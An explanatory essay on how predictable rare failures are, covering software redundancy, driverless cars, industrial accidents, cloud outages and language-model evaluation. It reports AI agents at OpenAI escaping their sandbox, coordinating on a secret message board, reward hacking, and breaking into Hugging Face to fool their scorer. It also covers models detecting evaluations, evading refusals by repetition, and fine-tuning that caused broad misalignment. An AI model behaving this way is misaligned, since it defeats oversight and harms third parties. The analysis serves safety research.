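N-version programming is an attempt to build an extremely reliable system from several moderately reliable programs when nobody can show that a single program is reliable enough. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. With three versions, it fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each fails with probability *p* per run, independently of the others, the chance of this is about 3*p*^2. Butler and Finelli took *p* as one in a million and assumed one run per second, which gives roughly one failure in 10^8 hours. If the versions aren't independent, the same three programs could have up to a 1 per cent chance of failing in a single hour.

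Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The experimenters then ran every version on a million inputs meant to resemble real use. The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. If they had failed independently at that rate, two or more versions would be expected to fail together on at most about 180 of the million inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on a couple of those, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

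Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a reason to expect this in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. Two versions then both fail with probability

E[θ^2] = (E[θ])^2 + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term on the right is what independence predicts, and the second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard and each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on any of them, but no version ever fails on the rest. Each version fails on one input in 1,000. Independence predicts a joint failure on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000.

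An experiment like this can refute independence, but it can't confirm it when failures are very rare, which is where independence matters most. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10^5 hours and fail together once in 10^7 hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer, but a century of testing would most likely reveal none even at the higher rate.

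The idea has recently come back because language models have made programs easy to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Versions from a single language model seem more likely to share mistakes than versions from 27 students, because the model is a common source of error.

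### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

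Fleets have since driven enough miles for some comparisons. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars were in 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the paper's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the result depends on how well the benchmark matches the roads the cars used, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

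That distance was still too short to establish how often people die. Even with no deaths, 56.7 million miles would give an upper limit of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure them sooner. But using injuries to draw conclusions about deaths means assuming that driverless crashes are about as likely to be fatal as crashes with human drivers, which may not be true.

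### What the bound depends on

The rule of three holds only if testers sample from the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions the system will meet in real use. Suppose night driving makes up 5 per cent of the tests but 50 per cent of the use. The failure rate in use could then be ten times the rate in testing. More generally, the limit becomes 3*w*/*n*, where *w* is the largest ratio between how often any type of input occurs in use and how often it occurs in the tests. If the tests leave out snow, they put no limit on how often the car will fail in snow.

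The system also has to stay the same. Strictly speaking, every change to the program restarts the count, because a new version may fail where the old one did not. Waymo's mileage covers many versions of its software, so it is evidence about a series of related systems. An engineer may have good reason to think a small update is harmless, but that reason comes from knowing the program rather than from the mileage.

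Finally, a test reveals a failure only if someone notices it. If checkers catch only a fraction *d* of failures, a clean run of *n* tests shows that the failure rate is probably below 3/(*dn*), rather than 3/*n*. That limit is ten times higher if they catch one failure in ten. Crashes are hard to miss, but wrong medical advice can look correct. Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

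Symons and Horner doubt that statistics can be trusted with software. In *Software intensive science* (2014), they argue that programs have so many conditional branches that nobody can characterise their error distribution, the pattern in which errors are spread. Their *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* extends the claim to any finite being, however clever, bound by mathematics and the speed of light. They reason that statistical inference works only if the errors form a random variable, roughly a quantity for which a consistent set of probabilities exists. Someone could add code that breaks this condition to an otherwise ordinary program, and a finite sample might miss it. They conclude that nobody can know that statistics applies, and the only other method they recognise is to test every path.

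The zero-failure bound does not need an error distribution of this kind. Each trial either passes or fails, and the bound limits only *p*, the share of the operational profile made up of bad inputs, however they are scattered among the paths. The condition about random variables also always holds for a program that reads a limited number of bits. Such a program has finitely many possible inputs, and once each has a probability, every set of them does too. A random sample may miss the added code, but the 5 per cent already allows for that. If the code fails on more than 3/*n* of the inputs in the profile, a sample of *n* will miss all of those inputs less than one time in twenty.

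The objection is more persuasive for scientific software, which is Symons and Horner's concern. Researchers often run a simulation on a problem nobody has tried before, so there may be no settled profile to sample from. They may also need to know how large an error is likely to be, and a series of tests without failures only puts an upper bound on how often errors are likely to occur.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

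A company might test a language model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send it billions a day. If the test finds no failures, the zero-failure bound is 0.3 per cent, which would still allow three million failures per billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more out of a small test. Their method works like this:

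1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and collect *m* queries of the sort that people will send.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance *p* that an answer to it shows the behaviour. A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses once may still succeed one time in 1,000. Testers can repeat the query many times. For one exact answer, they can instead calculate *p* from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.
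3. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which goes up as *p* goes up.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring at least that high.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. Converting the score at that point back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of the *n* queries.

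The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a much shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. In one of these, the Gumbel, the fraction of values above a given level eventually falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that fraction follows a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores are of this type. They support the assumption with an informal argument about how language models improve with training, but rely mainly on checking the forecasts.

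Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one query in 100 scores at least −2 and one in 1,000 scores at least −1.5. Those scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.06 per cent and 1 per cent. Each tenfold drop in the fraction of queries adds 0.5 to the score, so at one query in 100,000 the line reaches −0.5, which corresponds to 19 per cent. A tester who has never seen a query succeed more than about one time in 100 would therefore forecast that, among 100,000 queries, one will succeed about one time in five.

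Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings, including evaluations with as few as 100 queries, this fell to 72 per cent. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

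Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings that are just as harmful. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also gave a model 100,000 different system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job. They then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does elsewhere.

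These forecasts are useful, but they aren't upper limits like 3/*n*. They depend on the line staying straight beyond the data, and the researchers could check this only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. A backdoor that responds to one secret phrase may not affect the scores of ordinary queries, in which case no line through those scores would reveal it. The tester also has to name the behaviour first, so the method can forecast the rate of a failure only if somebody has already predicted that kind of failure.

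### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a narrower problem with a more exact answer. They ask how likely a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is to be one particular token, given a precise description of how inputs arise. If that probability is far below 1/*n*, *n* random inputs will almost always produce no examples, so the tester can't distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20.

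One way to estimate how often a model produces a rare output is importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately draws inputs that are likely to produce the output and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one input in 10^8 produces the output. If the tester changes the sampling so that these inputs turn up one time in 100, each is a million times too common, so she counts each as a millionth of an example and the average comes out at 10^−8 again. Another approach is to fit a simple distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculate how much of it lies in the region that produces the output. In experiments on small models, importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

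*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches a first level of closeness to the unwanted output, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through eight levels, the probability of reaching the last is 10^−8, and the tester never has to estimate anything rarer than one in ten. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates so that no other estimate scores better on average than the true probability. Accurate estimates matter because an underestimate can hide a real danger and an overestimate wastes effort on a false alarm.

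### Attackers, and systems that behave differently under test

All of these methods assume that inputs in use come from the same source as inputs in testing. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing inputs that cause failures. If one input in a billion makes a model misbehave, ordinary users may rarely encounter it, but someone who finds it can send it every day. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers, and they name this as a limitation of their work.

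An attacker can use an unreliable input by repeating it. If a query succeeds with probability *p* each time, about 3/*p* attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. A model that refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 will probably comply at least once if a program repeats the request 3,000 times, unless the provider blocks the repetition.

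Repeating a test doesn't help if the system behaves differently during the test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More runs of the same test would have measured emissions under test conditions more precisely, but not emissions on the road. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

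A language model could behave differently in tests and in real use without anyone having programmed it to. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A tester therefore can't assume that the model will behave the same way in real use, though this doesn't show that it would behave worse.

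Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries people send. The provider could then revise the forecast as the queries change, and might see a failure coming. The provider would still have to decide how many people should use the system while collecting that evidence.

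## What accidents, outages and incidents show

We can also investigate whether failures are predictable by studying past ones and asking what people could have known beforehand. The best-known theory of this sort is in *Normal Accidents* (1984), by Charles Perrow, the Yale sociologist whom Wulf considered only partly right. Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents normal because they are bound to happen eventually, not because they are common.

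### Perrow's normal accidents

Every large plant has small faults, such as stuck valves and blown fuses. Engineers tolerate them because each is harmless by itself, but Perrow worried about combinations. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has 1,000 parts and each is broken 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Any particular three are broken together one-millionth of the time. But there are about 166 million ways to choose three parts, so on average about 166 such combinations are present at any moment. Almost all of them do no harm, and nobody could study all 166 million possible combinations to find the ones that do.

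*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the two properties that Perrow thought made a system prone to these accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in unfamiliar ways that are hard to see. The other is tight coupling, where effects spread quickly and automatically, with little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department won't immediately spread to physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, because everyone can see which step has stopped. Perrow thought that nuclear plants had both properties, so their operators might not understand what was going wrong and would have little time to find out.

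His main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Moisture from a blocked water filter tripped some valves and cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but valves on their pipes were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to let out pressure, as it should have, but it stuck open while a light in the control room made it look closed. (Downer wrongly writes that the valve failed to open.) Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

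An engineer at the company that made the Three Mile Island reactor had predicted this kind of failure, and much of the path to it, more than a year in advance, though nobody could have been expected to predict the filter, the tag and the valve together. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. The engineer then warned in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

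Perrow's argument from combinations shares a gap with Wulf's argument from states. Many different combinations of failures can drain a reactor, but they all lower the water level. The operators at Three Mile Island had no instrument that measured this level directly. Such an instrument would have helped them whichever parts had failed.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Under Perrow's theory, an aircraft carrier should be very dangerous. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied how some organisations run hazardous technology with so few disasters. They looked at the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts suggested calling an organisation a high reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands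 of times but didn't.

Later researchers described habits that such organisations share, none of which requires listing the possible failures in advance. Their staff report small errors promptly and treat them as signs that something is wrong with the whole system. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank.

These findings don't refute Perrow, because he never said how often normal accidents happen. Tens of thousands of operations without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate of one in 100,000. An organisation could be as good as the Berkeley group thought and still eventually have an accident it couldn't prevent.

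The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test of Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had taken extraordinary care and no weapon had ever exploded by accident. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he took for an intruder, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, the one ordering pilots to take off. They started their nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

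Sagan also found that a precaution could create a new danger. In the 1960s the air force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether there had been an attack. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in a real attack.

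Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. I think the fact that the close calls happened does support him, but it's less clear whether the way they ended does. When an officer stops armed fighter jets by driving at them, that may be luck or the sort of improvisation that the Berkeley group admired.

Critics often object that few accidents fit Perrow's definition. Perrow agreed, and said that Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl were not normal accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins considers this a major limitation. He also complains that people can argue endlessly over which accidents qualify, and that the theory gives little help with prevention. Downer replies that the theory is useful because people can learn from it that some accidents can't be prevented, and that the only certain defence is not to build the system. But an engineer would need to know how much of the danger is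 unavoidable, and Perrow gives no way to measure that.

### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false

Perrow thought that engineers could avoid accidents with a single technical cause by testing and inspecting properly. Downer disagrees. He defines an epistemic accident as one caused by a false technical assumption that engineers had good reason to believe at the time.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot length of the cabin's roof and walls tore off. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin to prevent this. Straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that the skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed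 for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed inspectors would find any crack well before it reached that length.

Boeing had tested these beliefs. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many as they expected in the aircraft's working life, without producing any major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, its panels were badly bonded, and salt water had crept between them. Tiny cracks formed at a whole row of rivets, then joined almost at once into one crack longer than 40 inches. Boeing's tests had left out the conditions that led to this failure, as tests of a driverless car might leave out snow.

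Downer's epistemic accidents, unlike Perrow's normal accidents, are likely to happen again. The exact events of Three Mile Island might never recur, but other ageing 737s would probably have failed in the same way if investigators had not found the cause. Engineers can therefore learn from epistemic accidents. Downer also expects more of them in innovative systems, whose designers have less experience to draw on. In a later book, *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that tests and models alone could not have achieved the near-perfect reliability that people demand of the most dangerous technologies.

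I am less sure than Downer that nobody could have foreseen the Aloha accident. Boeing had already warned airlines about the poor bonding, and in 1987 the US Federal Aviation Administration had ordered inspections of some of the joints. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, and a passenger told them she had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding. People had foreseen cracks at the joints, but not that small cracks could join up too fast for the straps to contain them.

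### Errors that the software had reported

Perrow and Downer both studied physical machinery. There is good evidence that many of the worst failures in computer systems were much easier to prevent. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems for storing and analysing data. They counted 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost data or normal access.

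In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. When a program cannot reach another machine, for example, it raises an error, and a programmer must have written instructions for what to do next. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the instructions ignored the error or merely recorded it. In another 8 per cent, they shut down the whole system over an error that didn't call for it. One cluster of 4,000 machines failed because a programmer had left a note reading "TODO" where the instructions should have been.

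Mistakes as plain as these caused 35 per cent of the catastrophic failures, and a reviewer could have spotted them without understanding the rest of the system. In another 23 per cent, the instructions were so wrong that running them once would have exposed the fault. Yuan and colleagues say simple testing could have prevented both groups, which together make up 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. That is 28 failures out of 48, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. One system, HBase, accounted for 21 of the 48.

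The paths to failure were much harder to predict. Of all 198 failures, 77 per cent needed more than one event, such as starting a service and then losing contact with a machine, and the order of events usually mattered. Yuan and colleagues conclude that testers who start from a system's inputs may never find these sequences. They recommend working backwards from each piece of error-handling code to create a situation that makes it run. Testers can then check what the program does when a connection is lost without having to predict why it will be lost. There are also far fewer error handlers than paths to failure.

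Yuan and colleagues then wrote a tool that looks for the most obvious mistakes and ran it on nine distributed systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and the developers have fixed or confirmed 143 of these. This is better evidence that failures can be predicted than the 58 per cent figure, because the tool found faults before any failure had revealed them. Some of them might never have caused any trouble, like the rare faults Adams found in IBM's software.

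The remaining third of the catastrophic failures involved situations the developers had not thought of. In one, a machine with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The system accepted the reports without checking them, and treated good data as lost for everyone. A developer could have predicted that some machine would send false reports, but it is harder to think of one that sends them about nearly every block it reads.

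### Overload that sustains itself

Some outages do not stem from a faulty line of code. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes failures in which a temporary problem overloads a system and the overload sustains itself after the problem has been fixed.

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A brief fault creates a queue so long that every sender gives up before an answer arrives, and each sends its request three times in all. The server then receives 2,100 requests a second. It spends its time answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so the queue keeps growing even after engineers repair the fault. If the normal load had been below 333 requests a second, tripling it would have kept it below 1,000, and the queue would have emptied.

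Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). They found 21 cases, marking some as only plausible because the reports lacked detail, and added one from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were of this type. Engineers' mistakes, including faulty updates and unnoticed bugs, triggered about 45 per cent of the cases, and surges in traffic played a part in about 35 per cent. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. The longest lasted over three days, and engineers usually had to turn away traffic to end the overload.

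Bronson and colleagues wrote that these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict, and Huang and colleagues call them emergent. But an engineer who knows the pattern can look for it, and checking the server in the example takes only one multiplication. Real systems are much harder to analyse, and operators run them near the limit on purpose because spare capacity is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache in front that answers 90 per cent of requests, the two can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. The operator can foresee that kind of failure when installing the cache, but Huang and colleagues say that choosing how close to the limit to run is still a best guess.

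### Three large outages

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, one part of its software was designed to receive 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier update allowed any value for the 21st input. The July update was the first to require a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing input and crashed.

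CrowdStrike could have predicted this failure, since one test with a particular value in the 21st place would have revealed it. It could also have limited the damage without predicting this specific failure, by sending the update to a few customers first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed every time they started could not easily receive the correction.

The outage at Amazon Web Services on 19 and 20 October 2025 was harder to foresee. Amazon reported that two copies of a program were updating the internet address records of its DynamoDB database. One copy, which was unusually slow, overwrote a new set of records with an old one just as the other copy was deleting old sets, and this left the database with no address. This is called a race condition, and it is one of the best-known kinds of fault in distributed systems. Ordinary testing would probably have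 missed this one because it depended on an unlikely delay. A model checker might have found it. Amazon had used such tools on DynamoDB itself, but the fault was in the software that managed its addresses.

The database was working again in under three hours, but Amazon took about 14 hours to fully restore its service for starting virtual machines. The system that kept track of the physical servers had such a backlog that each task timed out before finishing, which created more work. Amazon called this congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. The collapse fits the pattern that Bronson and colleagues had described four years earlier. Amazon could therefore have foreseen both kinds of failure, but could hardly have predicted when one would set off the other.

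Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had an outage on 18 November 2025. A change to a database's permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. The rows went into a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines every few minutes to help them recognise automated visitors. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200 entries, and the program that read it crashed. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, and they took about three hours to restore most traffic.

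This is very close to what Yuan and colleagues had described in 2014. A programmer had foreseen that the file might be too long, and the software detected the problem but responded by crashing. A test with 201 entries would have exposed the fault, even if nobody had foreseen the duplicate rows. On 5 December Cloudflare had another outage, lasting about 25 minutes, after a different change also reached its whole network at once. By then this kind of failure was familiar, and the company was already working on a remedy.

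### The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by operating software. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions.

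Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

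OpenAI already knew about one contributing factor, reward hacking, in which an AI system cheats at a task to get a higher score. Researchers have known about this behaviour for at least a decade, and OpenAI says it had invested heavily in finding and correcting it. OpenAI had also chosen a test meant to measure hacking ability, and had run it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. So it had reason to expect that some agents would cheat, and that those agents would be good at breaking into computer systems.

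The test made cheating more likely. OpenAI found afterwards that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some of the 198 may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI had less warning that the agents would organise themselves. It trains some models to work together, but many of these agents had no tools for doing so. During the investigation, it found rare cases in training where agents without such tools had collaborated anyway, and it believes the habit carried over from teamwork training. On the message board, agents divided up the work, took on assignments from one another and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the others. A few refused to take part and said the attack was wrong.

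Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool OpenAI's scoring program. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, but many assumed that the program would also check how they had got them. It made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's own account still describes looking up solutions as a main cause.

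OpenAI also had specific warnings. According to its timeline, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought down the service through which they communicated. The security staff who repaired it removed the message board without realising what it was, because the people in charge did not know what the internal team had seen. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

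From late May, OpenAI as an organisation had enough information to predict that its agents would again communicate and reach the internet without permission. It could not have been expected to predict that they would choose Hugging Face, and some of the security flaws they used were unknown to anyone. The case fits Barry Turner's theory better than Perrow's later one. Turner, a British sociologist, studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that people had ignored warnings before each of them. He called these disasters failures of foresight.

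The evidence about the warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for broader inquiries to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full inquiry could take months.

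### Hindsight and the systems nobody studies

All of these cases look clearer now than they did at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked them how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who had been told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. An investigator who knows which valve stuck has the same difficulty judging how likely that failure seemed beforehand.

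In 84 per cent of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the system had logged every event that led to the failure. But when they reproduced 73 of the failures with as little other activity as possible, the median log still contained 824 messages. Someone who knew what had happened could pick out the important ones, but an engineer on duty would have seen them among hundreds of others, and on most days none of the messages would have mattered.

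Hindsight also affects estimates of what a safeguard would have done. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, if it had been running on these tests. But it also says it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this sort of behaviour, so a monitor running in June might have missed some of it.

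Another limitation is that researchers seldom compare systems that failed with systems that didn't. Perrow began with accidents and the Berkeley group with organisations that avoided them, so neither could say how often an organisation with certain habits has an accident. To find out, someone would have to choose organisations without knowing their accident records. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has a similar bias, because an error that a program handles correctly produces no failure to report. They found that mishandled errors caused 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures they studied, but they can't say what fraction of mishandled errors lead to a catastrophe. Huang and colleagues could find only outages that a company had chosen to describe in public.

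A count of ignored warnings has the same weakness. If engineers record 10,000 oddities a year and one precedes an accident, investigators will find a warning that, in hindsight, someone should have acted on. To judge whether the engineers were careless, the investigators would need to know how many of the other 9,999 had looked just as bad. The engineers' foresight would be easier to judge if they had written down, before the accident, which oddities they expected to cause one.

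## Experiments on whether language-model failures can be predicted

An experimenter can avoid hindsight bias by asking people to predict a result before they know it. A group of AI safety researchers did this in early 2025 with a discovery they had made by accident. They had trained language models to write insecure code, for a project on whether models can describe their own learned habits. When the researchers asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves much lower than before the training. The researchers then tested the models and found that they did behave badly.

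### A result that surprised researchers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, by giving the finished model extra training on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for code, followed by code with a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways nobody had asked for. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

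Small changes to the examples made the effect disappear. Models behaved normally when they were trained on the same requests with secure code, or on the same insecure code with requests that asked for it, for example for a computer security class.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions. In their later *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a misalignment rate of about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, but only about 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A referee pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that misalignment was much rarer on a further set of questions the team had fixed in advance, at around 3 per cent or less for every model but GPT-4o.

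Before publishing, Owain Evans's team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, said the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. He later called this "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, so it can't show precisely how many experts would have been surprised. But the respondents only had to recognise a plausible result in a list, which is easier than thinking of it, as a developer has to.

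People failed to predict what kind of failure would occur. Everyone expected a model trained on insecure code to write insecure code, but few expected it to recommend hiring a hitman. Once the result was public, many people said it was obvious. Colin Fraser, another commentator, had predicted beforehand that interfering with some of a model's preferences would unpredictably disturb others, but he did not call the result obvious and admitted that it still surprised him. His prediction was right, but only about as specific as Wulf's "here we know".

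The journal's referees disagreed too. One called the result very surprising, while another thought it followed from a 2024 discovery by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single pattern inside a model controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If training on bad code weakens that pattern, the referee argued, the model will become less safe in general. Betley and colleagues replied convincingly that a model that has lost its refusals will help users who ask for something harmful, but their model gave harmful answers to users who hadn't asked for anything harmful. They had also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing, which did not show the same broad misalignment.

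### Explanations, and whether they predict anything

Evans's explanation is that the training changes the character a model plays. A model learns from its original training text to imitate many sorts of people, and later training makes it play a helpful assistant. Examples of secretly insecure code don't fit that character. They would fit an assistant who sabotages code and is otherwise kind, but such people hardly ever appear in the text. People who are bad in many ways appear often, so training on the examples moves the model towards that kind of character. Evans doesn't consider this a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

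Researchers have found support for it inside the models. An OpenAI team found that training a model on insecure code strengthened an internal feature associated with toxic characters. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, another team found a single direction in a Qwen model's internal activity that controls the misalignment. Adding this direction to a normal model made up to 50 per cent of its answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model made the misalignment go away.

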